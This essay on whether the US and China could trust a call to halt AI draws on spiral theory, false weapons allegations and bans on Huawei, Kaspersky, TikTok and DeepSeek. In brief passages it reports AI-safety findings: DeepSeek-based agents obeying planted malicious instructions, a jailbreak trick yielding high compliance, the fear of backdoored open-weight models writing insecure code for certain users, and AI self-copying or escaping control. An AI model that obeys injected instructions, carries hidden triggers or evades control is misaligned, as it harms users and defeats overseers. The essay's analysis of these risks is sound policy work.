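The fourth step leads to the next round, because each side now has what looks like proof. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) argues that leaders with peaceful intentions usually assume that others can see those intentions. He gives the example of Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Reagan, who said that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure what the Soviets wanted. Perle reasoned that if the Soviets were peaceful, the buildup would only waste money. He left out the possibility that it would frighten peaceful Soviets into building more weapons themselves.

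Hostile acts drive a spiral more than friendly acts reverse it, partly because friendly acts attract less attention. Jervis notes that the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression in the West.

A spiral can develop even when rivals understand each other. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) describes the underlying problem, the *security dilemma*. No authority above states can enforce their promises, so each has to protect itself, and much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* therefore distinguishes states that knowingly harm a rival because they see no other way to be safe from states that overlook the harm or wrongly expect threats to make the rival give in. American chip controls are closest to the first case, since their supporters openly say they want to slow China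 down. Better explanations from Washington would do little to end that kind of spiral.

### The deterrence model

Sometimes distrust is correct. In the *deterrence model*, one state really is aggressive, and the danger comes from appeasing it. It takes a concession as a sign of weakness and asks for more. It may then ignore a serious warning because it no longer believes the other side will fight. The usual example is Hitler in the 1930s. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American journalist that his own government would answer Western concessions with further demands.

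According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching summary of Jervis's chapter, conciliation is safer than threats if the spiral model applies, and the reverse is true if the deterrence model does. A rival's behaviour often doesn't show which model applies, because a frightened state and an ambitious one will both build weapons, look for allies and bargain hard.

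Even a long run of threats and counter-threats does not show that the spiral model explains a conflict. Tension between Japan and the United States rose throughout the 1930s as each responded to the other's moves. Jervis nevertheless thinks the model does not explain the war that followed, because the two countries' aims were incompatible. Japan wanted to dominate China, and the United States would rather fight than allow it.

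Jervis compares the problem to tracking ships. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships sailing towards Norway and expected them to break out into the Atlantic. Observers could not tell a breakout from an invasion of Norway until the routes for the two plans divided, so each earlier sighting seemed to confirm the wrong guess.

If the United States offers a halt to AI and China asks for better terms, China may fear a trick, as the spiral model suggests, or think the Americans are desperate, as the deterrence model suggests. If China then speeds up chip production, it may be protecting itself from the next round of export controls or following a plan to take the lead that it would have pursued anyway. Washington could help distinguish these explanations by lifting one control and waiting. A matching limit from China would count against the deterrence model, while a demand to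 lift the next control, with nothing offered in return, would count against the spiral model. But officials who already believe the deterrence model will think this test is too dangerous to run.

Even a perfect understanding of the rival would not always resolve the dilemma. Jervis points out that if each of two countries feels safe only with the larger army, they cannot both feel safe, however peaceful they are. If American and Chinese leaders each feel safe only when they are ahead in AI, a messenger who removed their suspicion of each other would not solve the problem.

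### John Foster Dulles and Soviet conciliation

The best-known study of a leader who discounted a rival's friendly acts is Ole Holsti's *The belief system and national images* (1962), about John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti started from the idea that leaders act on their image of a situation, which may be wrong. He coded 3,584 statements about the Soviet Union from 434 of Dulles's public speeches, testimonies and press conferences, according to how hostile, strong and successful Dulles described it as being, and whether he described it as good or bad.

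When Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful, but his opinion of its character hardly changed. He could therefore explain a friendly act as a result of Soviet troubles and give the Soviets no credit for it. When the Soviet government announced in May 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles told reporters that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

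A rival seen this way cannot prove that it has changed, because hostile acts confirm that it is hostile and friendly ones are taken as signs that pressure is working and should continue. But Dulles had some reason for his view of the troop cuts, since the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did want to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers. Holsti also studied what Dulles said in public, where an official may have reasons to sound tough. Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* finds that Dulles and President Dwight Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union, though not until 1956, three years after Stalin's death.

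If China offered to halt AI, someone in Washington who thinks China is hostile could say that it was doing so because export controls had worked, and conclude that it was time to tighten them. If the United States made the offer after Chinese models had nearly caught up, a Chinese official could say that it was doing so because it was losing its lead, and conclude that China should press ahead.

### Who should call for a halt

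Reactive devaluation predicts that a proposal to halt AI will be received worst when it comes from someone the listeners already regard as an opponent. Amodei was badly placed in both capitals, because Beijing saw him as an American who wanted to contain China and the White House saw him as a domestic critic. The Israeli hawks distrusted their own dovish government, which suggests that American sceptics would be more receptive to an American official known for being tough on China. Beijing would probably be even less receptive to that official than to Amodei.

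In the arms study, Americans rated the proposal nearly as favorably when it was attributed to neutral analysts as when it was attributed to their own president. If the same holds in China, an independent group could write the text of a halt, and each government could present it at home as its own policy. Scientists from both countries have already written joint texts. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, agreed on a list of things AI systems should never do, such as copying themselves without human approval.

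Both sides have to see a messenger as neutral. In *The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations*, Maoz expected, based on reactive devaluation, that Israelis would respond better to a call for Israeli concessions from an American source. But the United States was Israel's closest ally, and no country has a comparable standing with both Washington and Beijing. The benefit of a neutral messenger might also not last. If China accepted a neutral plan first, some Americans would take its acceptance as evidence against the plan, as Israelis did when they read that the Palestinians had accepted an Israeli proposal. It would be safer for both governments to announce their acceptance together.

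All this is extrapolated from nuclear weapons and the Middle East, because there is little direct evidence about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment that varies whether governments or private firms developed a proposed regulation, and whether it is national or international. Its hypotheses are that people will prefer rules from governments to rules from firms, and international rules to national ones. The experiment bears on whether a company should be the one to call for a halt, but it does not compare a person's own government with a rival's. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) attaches the names of rival powers (Russia, the United States, the European Union and China) to otherwise identical policies, such as a shared customs platform, but it measures the reactions of language models rather than people. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment of showing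 Americans and Chinese the same halt agreement attributed to different proposers.

If the spiral model is right, who delivers a call for a halt matters less than what the caller's government is doing at the time. A call that coincides with new chip controls will look like part of an attack, even if it comes from a neutral scientist. If the deterrence model is right, a neutral messenger helps very little, because independent experts can vouch that the terms are fair but not that a rival will keep to them.

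The teaching summary from MIT OpenCourseWare lists conditions that make concessions riskier, including when a concession makes the rival better able to take more. This condition applies strongly to AI because advanced AI helps to build better AI, so a country that gains ground during a halt might keep gaining afterwards. Even someone who thinks the rival is probably sincere therefore has a reason to want checks and a way out. Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if the guess about the other side's intentions is wrong.

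One of his hypotheses from 1968 is that people explain away evidence more easily when it arrives piece by piece than when it arrives all at once. A government that wanted to change its rival's mind would therefore do better to announce several conciliatory steps on one day than to spread them over a year.

The government that receives an offer can also guard against misreading it. Jervis proposed assigning some officials to defend an unpopular interpretation. He argued that in 1962 only someone trying to prove that the Soviets would take great risks was likely to notice that certain ships bound for Cuba had unusually large hatches and were riding high in the water. That meant the cargo was bulky but light, and probably missiles. An official in Washington or Beijing could have the opposite job of looking for evidence that the other side's call to halt AI was sincere, since colleagues who expect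 a trick have little reason to look for it.

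## False and unproven weapons allegations and the loss of trust in warnings

People may also distrust a rival's warning because earlier warnings were false. Since the 1950s, governments have repeatedly accused each other of using or preparing banned weapons on evidence that turned out not to support the accusation. Some accusers fabricated the charge, some made an honest mistake, and some drew a false conclusion from true facts. These false charges make it harder to convince people of a real danger, and people would doubt a call to halt AI for the same reason.

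### Germ warfare in Korea

On 22 February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea accused the United States of using aircraft to drop insects infected with plague and cholera. Two weeks later the Chinese foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, said that 448 American aircraft had spread germs over northeast China. China displayed insects and containers and published confessions from about 25 captured American airmen. All of the airmen retracted their confessions after they went home.

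The United States asked the Red Cross to investigate, and the United Nations offered help from the World Health Organization. China and North Korea rejected both bodies as politically biased and invited two commissions of their own choosing. Joseph Needham, a British biochemist, led the better-known one, which endorsed the charge in a 669-page report without doing any fieldwork. When a reporter asked what proof he had that a plague sample came from where the Chinese said it did, Needham answered, "None. We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists."

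In 1998 a Japanese newspaper published excerpts from twelve Soviet documents, which the historian Kathryn Weathersby translated in *Deceiving the Deceivers*. In statements from 1953, Soviet officials described helping the North Koreans create false plague zones and setting off explosions to scare away visiting scientists. In May 1953, two months after Stalin's death, the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that the accusations were "fictitious" and that the campaign should stop.

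Someone copied the documents by hand in a closed archive, and the security chief Lavrenty Beria had collected the statements in them to use against a rival. Weathersby still thinks the documents are genuine, because their details fit other sources and would have been very hard to forge. Leitenberg (2016), in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, reproduces two more documents that authenticate them. Endicott and Hagerman, in *Comment on Milton Leitenberg's article*, maintain that some questions remain open. But Soviet leaders ended a useful propaganda campaign and insulted their main ally over it, which they had little reason to do if the biological weapons charge was true.

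The campaign probably began as a mistake. Weathersby thinks that Chinese commanders sincerely blamed American planes for outbreaks of disease, and that Mao continued the campaign after learning that they were wrong. American conduct had made the charge easier to believe. After the Second World War, the United States gave immunity to Japanese officers who had used germ weapons in China, in exchange for their data. General Douglas MacArthur's command then twice falsely denied knowing about the Japanese programme, so the American government had already lied about germ warfare when its officials truthfully denied using germ weapons in Korea.

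### Yellow rain

The US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, made a similar charge in a speech in Berlin on 13 September 1981. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). Refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill, and an American university laboratory had found the toxins in a plant sample from Cambodia.

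UN experts interviewed refugees but could not enter Laos or Cambodia, and in 1982 they reported that they could neither prove nor dismiss the charge. Other scientists found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen. A team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, noticed that the pollen grains were hollow, as they are after honeybees digest them. Leaves with yellow spots did not have significantly higher toxin levels than other plants in the region, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. In 1984 Meselson and a bee specialist walked into a five-minute shower of bee droppings in a Thai forest, according to a newspaper report headlined *Scientists call "yellow rain" claim a lot of old bee faeces*.

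After reviewing declassified files, Meselson and Julian Robinson concluded in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that the evidence could be explained without any chemical or biological weapons other than riot-control agents. A few researchers still think some attacks took place, because bee droppings explain the spots but not every illness the refugees described.

Haig's charge looks like an honest error, but the government's later conduct is harder to excuse. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) shows that the administration included the charge in a 1984 report to Congress on Soviet violations and was still repeating it in 1987. The United States has never withdrawn it, according to ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021). Rivals have good reason to call a mistake a lie when a government repeats it without answering the evidence against it.

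### The AIDS campaign

The Soviet Union fabricated the claim that the United States had created AIDS. In 1983 an Indian newspaper with Soviet ties printed an anonymous letter whose writer blamed the disease on weapons research at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland, and said the research would soon move to Pakistan. The letter attracted little attention, as East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) recounts.

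In September 1985 the KGB, the Soviet security service, tried again. It told allied services that it wanted "to create a favorable opinion for us abroad" by blaming AIDS on secret American experiments, according to Kramer's *Lessons From Operation "Denver," the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (2020). The KGB and its East German counterpart used forged documents and supposed experts, including Jakob Segal, an East German biophysicist who argued that scientists at Fort Detrick had made the virus by combining two others.

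Virologists refuted the claim by tracing HIV to a chimpanzee virus that had passed to people in Central Africa early in the twentieth century, long before anyone could engineer a virus. The Soviet government distanced itself from the story in 1987, after American officials threatened to end joint AIDS research. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, admitted the KGB's part in it.

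The belief that HIV was man-made persisted after the campaign ended. Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn surveyed 500 African Americans by telephone for *Are HIV/AIDS Conspiracy Beliefs a Barrier to HIV Prevention Among African Americans?* (2005). About 48 percent agreed that HIV was man-made, and 27 percent agreed that AIDS came from a government laboratory. Men with stronger beliefs of this kind used condoms less consistently.

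The survey cannot show how much of this the KGB caused. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to study the disease. Many African Americans therefore had a reason unrelated to Soviet propaganda to suspect their government.

### Laboratories in Ukraine

Since March 2022 Russia has accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States did pay for many of these laboratories, under a programme that secures dangerous germs left from Soviet times and helps countries detect outbreaks. Russia's evidence included laboratory papers and an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes. PolitiFact notes that Russia made similar claims in 2018 about a laboratory in Georgia.

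The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Under Article V, a member can call a meeting to discuss its suspicions, and under Article VI, it can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Russia tried both. The Article V meeting, in September 2022, ended without agreement on whether Russia's allegations had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022).

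Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission of its own 15 members, so the investigators would have included the accuser and one of the accused. The draft resolution gave the commission until 30 November, about five weeks after Russia's complaint (Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022)). On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the resolution, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Russia's deputy ambassador said the vote showed that Western countries thought the law did not apply to them (The New Daily's *UN denies Russian bid for bioweapons probe* (2022)).

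UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate. Russia could therefore keep presenting the lack of an investigation as a cover-up.

In June 2026 the weapons allegation gained support from Washington. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced evidence of American funding for more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries and said that powerful people had hidden their existence (ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026)). She did not allege a weapons programme, and the published slides mostly list pathogens, permits, contractors and costs, such as $1.7 million for a diagnostic laboratory in Kherson. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, found that nothing in the slides supported her allegations and that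 two slides came from a Russian disinformation briefing.

Russian state media presented the announcement as proof of the original charge, under headlines such as Sputnik's *Ukraine's Biolabs* (2026). A presenter on Belarusian state television did the same, although his channel had talked about weapons, not just laboratories, in 2022 (Belarusian Investigative Center's *Antifake / Factcheck 26 June*). In October a Russian foreign ministry official repeated the claim that the Pentagon had supported work on components of biological weapons in Ukraine (Sputnik Arabic's *روسيا* (2026)).

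### How false warnings weaken true ones

False warnings make it reasonable to give later ones less weight. In the earlier example, a disinterested expert's warning raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 10 to 50 percent, because such experts gave false alarms in only 10 percent of safe cases. If a run of false claims persuades the listener that the false alarm rate is 30 percent, the same warning raises the estimate to only 25 percent (0.09 out of 0.09 + 0.27), even though the danger has not changed.

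Listeners could limit the damage by asking why a past warning was false. A fabrication casts doubt on the accuser's honesty, but an honest mistake casts doubt on its methods, which better laboratories could improve. If the accuser exaggerated, the underlying facts may still be true. But people often assume that a false claim was a lie. In an April 2005 Gallup poll, half of Americans said their government had deliberately misled them about Iraq's weapons, although a presidential commission had just blamed the false claims on mistakes by the intelligence agencies. People also confuse unproven charges with disproven ones. ADST writes that the UN found the yellow rain charge false, but the UN's experts had said only that they could not prove it.

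Researchers have measured the harm from false alarms more directly outside arms control. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. Since weather forecasters have no motive to deceive, this suggests that even honest errors can lead people to ignore warnings that would have saved their lives.

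Deception can do similar harm. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found in *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022) that vaccination rates then fell most in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, where people were receptive to Taliban propaganda against vaccines. The vaccines were as safe as before, but the CIA had given parents a reason to suspect the people offering them.

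A history of false charges also helps governments that are guilty. In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels. When the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support a military response, he admitted that public opinion had been "well and truly poisoned by the Iraq episode". He lost the vote by 285 to 272. Some opponents, however, accepted that Assad was guilty but doubted that bombing would help.

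Better evidence came after Assad's fall. According to Pandora Report, the new Syrian government announced in May 2026 that it had found chemical weapons hidden from international inspectors, including more than 20 rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Physical weapons are easier to check than testimony, though the new government has its own reasons to discredit Assad.

### Standing investigators and the dispute over Douma

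The commissions of 1952 and the one Russia proposed in 2022 could not have settled the allegations, because one side chose the investigators after the dispute had begun. The usual remedy is to appoint investigators before anyone knows whom they will judge.

In 1982, during the yellow rain dispute, the UN General Assembly authorised what became the Secretary-General's Mechanism. Any UN member can now ask the secretary-general to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, and governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance. In 2013 a team working under the mechanism confirmed that someone had used sarin at Ghouta, though its mandate didn't allow it to say who. The mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so it could not have settled Russia's claims about research in Ukraine.

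Chemical weapons also have a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), founded in 1997. A 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma showed that permanent inspectors can still become part of a quarrel:

- **7 April 2018:** An attack killed 43 people in Douma, then under rebel control. Syria and Russia said that the rebels had staged it. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site.
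- **March 2019:** The OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.
- **May 2019 to February 2020:** Leaked documents showed that an OPCW engineer, Ian Henderson, thought it more likely that someone had placed the two gas cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. A second former inspector complained that managers had suppressed doubts. The OPCW replied that neither man had seen all the evidence.
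- **January 2023:** A separate OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Russia and Syria rejected the finding.

The leaks were damaging because they revealed a disagreement that the published report had left out. Three governments had already bombed Syria over the attack, so a finding that no attack took place would have embarrassed them. This doesn't show that they influenced the inspectors, but it made it easy for Russia to argue that they had.

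The team that assigned blame was also vulnerable because its mandate was newer than the attack. Member states set it up in June 2018 under Western pressure, and before that the OPCW could say only whether an attack had happened (AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020)). An earlier panel run jointly with the UN could name culprits, but Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017, after the panel had blamed Syria for a sarin attack. Creating a body in advance therefore doesn't protect it if a powerful state can close it later.

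Syria's relations with the inspectors improved only after its government changed. The OPCW restored the country's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026), and in November its director-general praised Syria's help in destroying Assad's weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). The weapons found in May strengthen the case against Assad over sarin, but they are weaker evidence about Douma, where the poison was chlorine.

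### A body to confirm an AI emergency

The governments that would have to halt AI could likewise appoint investigators before anyone raises an alarm. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already test frontier models, but both belong to governments on one side of the rivalry. China has about as little reason to accept their findings in an emergency as the United States had to accept Needham's. A joint body would need Chinese and American staff, along with experts from countries that have no frontier company to protect. Its funding and mandate should last for a fixed term that no single government can cut short.

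The mandate would have to cover dangerous abilities as well as harm already done. The Secretary-General's Mechanism investigates only the use of weapons. A body similarly limited to investigating incidents could not confirm that a model was close to escaping control before it escaped.

Chemical inspectors send parts of the same sample to separate laboratories so that nobody has to trust any single laboratory. Similarly, teams from different countries could run the same tests on the same AI model without seeing each other's results. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and activity logs as soon as someone raised the alarm. If the teams disagreed, the body overseeing the tests should publish the minority's reasoning with its main finding, so that nobody could later leak it and claim it had been suppressed.

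Speed would be harder to achieve. The OPCW took almost eleven months to report that someone had probably used chlorine at Douma, and nearly five years to identify who was responsible. An AI developer could train a new generation of models in eleven months. But a decision to halt depends on whether the danger exists, not on who is to blame for it, so the body could report on the danger within days and leave fault for a later inquiry.

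Investigators would also sometimes be wrong. The yellow rain charge did lasting damage partly because the United States never withdrew it. If an alarm about AI proved false, the investigators would need to say so publicly and explain whether the cause was a faulty test, an overstated result or deliberate deceit, because each calls for a different response to the next alarm.

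## Bans on Huawei, Kaspersky, TikTok and DeepSeek and the charge of protectionism

In the weapons disputes, accusers could hope to discredit an enemy. When a government bans a foreign product as a security risk, its own companies may also gain the lost sales. The banned company can then allege *protectionism*, claiming that security is a pretext for shielding domestic firms from foreign competition. Since 2017 the United States and its allies have restricted Huawei, Kaspersky, TikTok and DeepSeek, and China has restricted the American chipmaker Micron. These cases resemble a call to halt AI because the governments mostly acted on a prediction of what a rival might do, not on proof of something it had done.

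### Huawei

Huawei, a Chinese company, makes equipment that runs mobile phone networks. Australia excluded it from the country's 5G networks in 2018. In May 2019 the United States put it on the "entity list", which stops American firms from selling it technology without government approval. American officials argued that the Chinese government could order Huawei to spy on its customers or shut down their networks, but they published little evidence that this had happened.

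The best public evidence came from Britain. Huawei owned a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearances had examined its products since 2010. In March 2019 the board supervising this work reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*). In the software for one 4G base station, inspectors found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and 304 partial copies. A later release had six full copies but still contained code with ten publicly known weaknesses, some dating from 2006. The inspectors could not confirm that the code they examined was the code running in British networks.

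A senior Huawei executive was the board's deputy chair, and the members agreed on the report unanimously. Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The Chinese news outlet Caixin Global also reported the findings, without disputing them, in *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019).

The British findings on Huawei supported only part of the American case, although a law firm's briefing, Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), treated them as backing for American concerns. British experts did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, which any skilled attacker could have exploited. Nobody had published a similar inspection of Huawei's main competitors, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, so the findings do not show that Huawei's code was worse than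 theirs.

Ericsson and Nokia stood to gain most from Huawei's exclusion. No American company makes a full range of 5G network equipment, which weakens the charge that the United States excluded Huawei to protect American companies. But American companies do compete with Huawei in phones and internet routers.

President Trump's own remarks made the security claim look like a pretext. On 23 May 2019, a week after the blacklisting, he called Huawei "very dangerous" but said it could be included in a trade deal with China, as The Japan Times (2019) reported. If Huawei's equipment could shut down a phone network, a trade deal would not change that. BBC's *Trump says Huawei could be part of trade deal* noted that Beijing was already accusing the United States of "bullying" the company. The timing also raised suspicion. American officials had reportedly discussed restrictions for years, but issued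 the order days after a round of trade talks failed, according to RSIS (2019), a Singapore research institute.

Two senators on the intelligence committee, Rubio and Warner (2019), wrote to the administration that "concerns that we are not sincere" were undermining its efforts to persuade allies. They noted that in 2018 the administration had lifted a seven-year ban on ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, at Xi Jinping's urging. The senators wanted to keep Huawei out, so they had a reason to stress the harm from bargaining, but some Europeans had publicly voiced the same concern.

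Britain banned Huawei from 5G in July 2020, partly because new US rules had cut the company off from chips made with American technology. According to Technology Decisions' *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G*, Britain's cybersecurity agency said it could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of Huawei's future equipment. Operators had to stop buying the equipment by the end of 2020 and must remove it by 2027. Huawei's British spokesman told Telecoms Tech News (2020) that the ban would push up bills and put the country in the "digital slow lane". The government expected it to delay 5G by a year. Later that year the Huawei oversight board reported limited progress in fixing defects but still judged the risks manageable, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*.

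In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a 36-month deadline for removing high-risk suppliers, which member states wanted to loosen (Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*). The telecoms industry's research arm estimated that removal would cost up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's figure (Huang (2026), *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official*). The Commission had also wanted to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. By early December member states had reportedly dropped that plan for fear of Chinese retaliation, though they kept the power to ban individual companies' equipment (Kitson (2026), *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*). Huawei could therefore still face restrictions (Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026)).

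Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines as certain EU countries move* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry accused European governments of "overstretching" national security. It also reports that the Austrian operator Magenta asked for clear security requirements and objective certification instead of exclusion by origin. Magenta uses Chinese equipment and would have to pay to replace it, but granting its request would also make the rules easier for outsiders to check.

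### Kaspersky

Kaspersky is a Russian antivirus company that competed with American ones such as Norton and McAfee. On 13 September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to find its products and begin removing them after 90 days. The department cited ties between company officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that can force the company to help it, according to Security Affairs' *Kaspersky Lab solutions banned from US government agencies*. Kaspersky (2017) denied having improper ties with any government. In October, American newspapers reported that Israeli spies had seen Russian hackers use the company's software to search for American secrets, but the US government never published proof. Kaspersky challenged the early bans in court and lost (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

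Kaspersky tried to win back trust by moving the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland and letting governments and business customers examine its source code. It opened the first of more than ten "transparency centres" for this purpose in Zurich in 2018. Such inspections can find faults in the current code, but antivirus software updates itself constantly, and Moscow might order the company to change the code after an inspection.

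In June 2024 the US Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) extended the ban to all American customers. The department did not need to find malicious code, because it argued from what Russia could do:

1. Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the security services, which the company did not dispute.
2. Antivirus software works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can reach everything on a computer.
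3. Russia could therefore use the company to copy files, install malicious programs or withhold updates from chosen customers.

Inspectors could not rule out the last danger by reading code, because a company that withholds an update leaves nothing suspicious in the program.

Kaspersky (2024) replied that the decision rested on "theoretical concerns" and that it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products. The department considered the company's offers inadequate because staff in Russia would keep their access. The department's full reasons are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge whether a workable compromise existed. Olav Lysne, a researcher quoted in TRT World's *Kaspersky ban undermines global fight to combat cyber threats*, thought the great powers trust each other too little to wait for solid evidence.

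The order exempted Kaspersky's training courses and threat reports, which compete with American services but give the company no access to anyone's computer. This exemption counts against a protectionist motive. American firms still gained from the order, which has no end date. Kaspersky closed its US business in 2024 and moved many customers to UltraAV, a product from the American company Pango.

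### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok, a video app with 170 million American users, from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The House had voted 352 to 65 for the measure and the Senate 79 to 18. Supporters feared that China would collect Americans' personal data and secretly influence what they watched.

There was stronger public evidence that China could exploit TikTok than that it had. TikTok collected a great deal of data, and Chinese law required ByteDance to cooperate with intelligence work. ByteDance admitted in 2022 that some employees had improperly obtained the data of American journalists, though they were trying to trace leaks from the company. TikTok answered that China had better ways to spy and so was unlikely to demand its data.

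The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. It held that Congress could act on a reasonable prediction that China would use the data, even if it had not yet done so. The justices relied only on the public record and set aside the government's classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this because TikTok had no chance to rebut evidence it could not see. TikTok argued that Congress's motive was doubtful because it had left alone other apps that collected as much data. The justices replied that TikTok's size and China's hold over it justified treating it differently. But they gave Congress's judgment substantial deference, so their ruling that the law was constitutional does not show that it was necessary.

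*Facebook paid GOP firm to malign TikTok* (2022), by Taylor Lorenz and Drew Harwell of the *Washington Post*, revealed that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was TikTok's largest competitor, had paid the consulting firm Targeted Victory to damage TikTok's reputation. The firm placed opinion articles and letters in local newspapers and spread stories about dangerous crazes on TikTok, some of which had begun on Facebook. Meta said that every platform should face scrutiny in line with its growth. In Yandle's terms, Meta was a bootlegger paying others to make the Baptists' moral case. The campaign is a good reason to distrust those articles, but it does little to explain why large majorities in both parties voted for the law two years later.

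Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but changed sides, saying in March 2024 that a ban would double Facebook's business. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland* records that, as president-elect, he asked the Supreme Court to delay the law. In office he postponed enforcement repeatedly, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. In March 2025 he suggested that he might cut tariffs on China to get a deal. A government that believed the app was an urgent danger would be unlikely to let it run for another year or consider cutting tariffs to get a deal.

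In January 2026 ByteDance handed control of much of TikTok's American business to a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investor from Abu Dhabi, each hold 15 percent, and ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent. The venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data but licenses it from ByteDance. This arrangement may conflict with the law, which forbids continued cooperation on running the algorithm.

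### DeepSeek and Chinese open-weight models

Within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority had blocked the company's app, and Australia, Taiwan and several American states had banned it from government devices. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it kept users' data in China, and told the Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it. China's Foreign Ministry said that Beijing never asks companies to collect data illegally, and accused other governments of politicising technology.

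South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek in February 2025 and found that the company had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance subsidiary without their consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April. Because the regulator identified a specific fault and let the company back once it took steps to correct it, the charge of protectionism would be hard to sustain.

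In September 2025 the US government published a technical case against DeepSeek, based on CAISI's tests of its models alongside American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Like the British findings on Huawei, these results show weak security, not Chinese sabotage. Unlike the British inspectors, CAISI compared the accused company with its competitors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then presented the results as proof that American AI dominates, which made the security test look like promotion of American products.

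OpenAI, which had the most obvious commercial interest, had already asked for restrictions. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it called DeepSeek "state-controlled", compared it with Huawei and proposed that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that threaten privacy and security. In the same document it asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted works. OpenAI may have believed its warning, but it made the warning alongside requests that would help its business.

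The data argument applies much less to DeepSeek's open-weight models than to its app, because a company that runs the weights on its own servers sends nothing to China. The remaining fear is that a developer could train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances, for instance by writing insecure code for certain users. Nobody can yet reliably rule this out by examining the weights.

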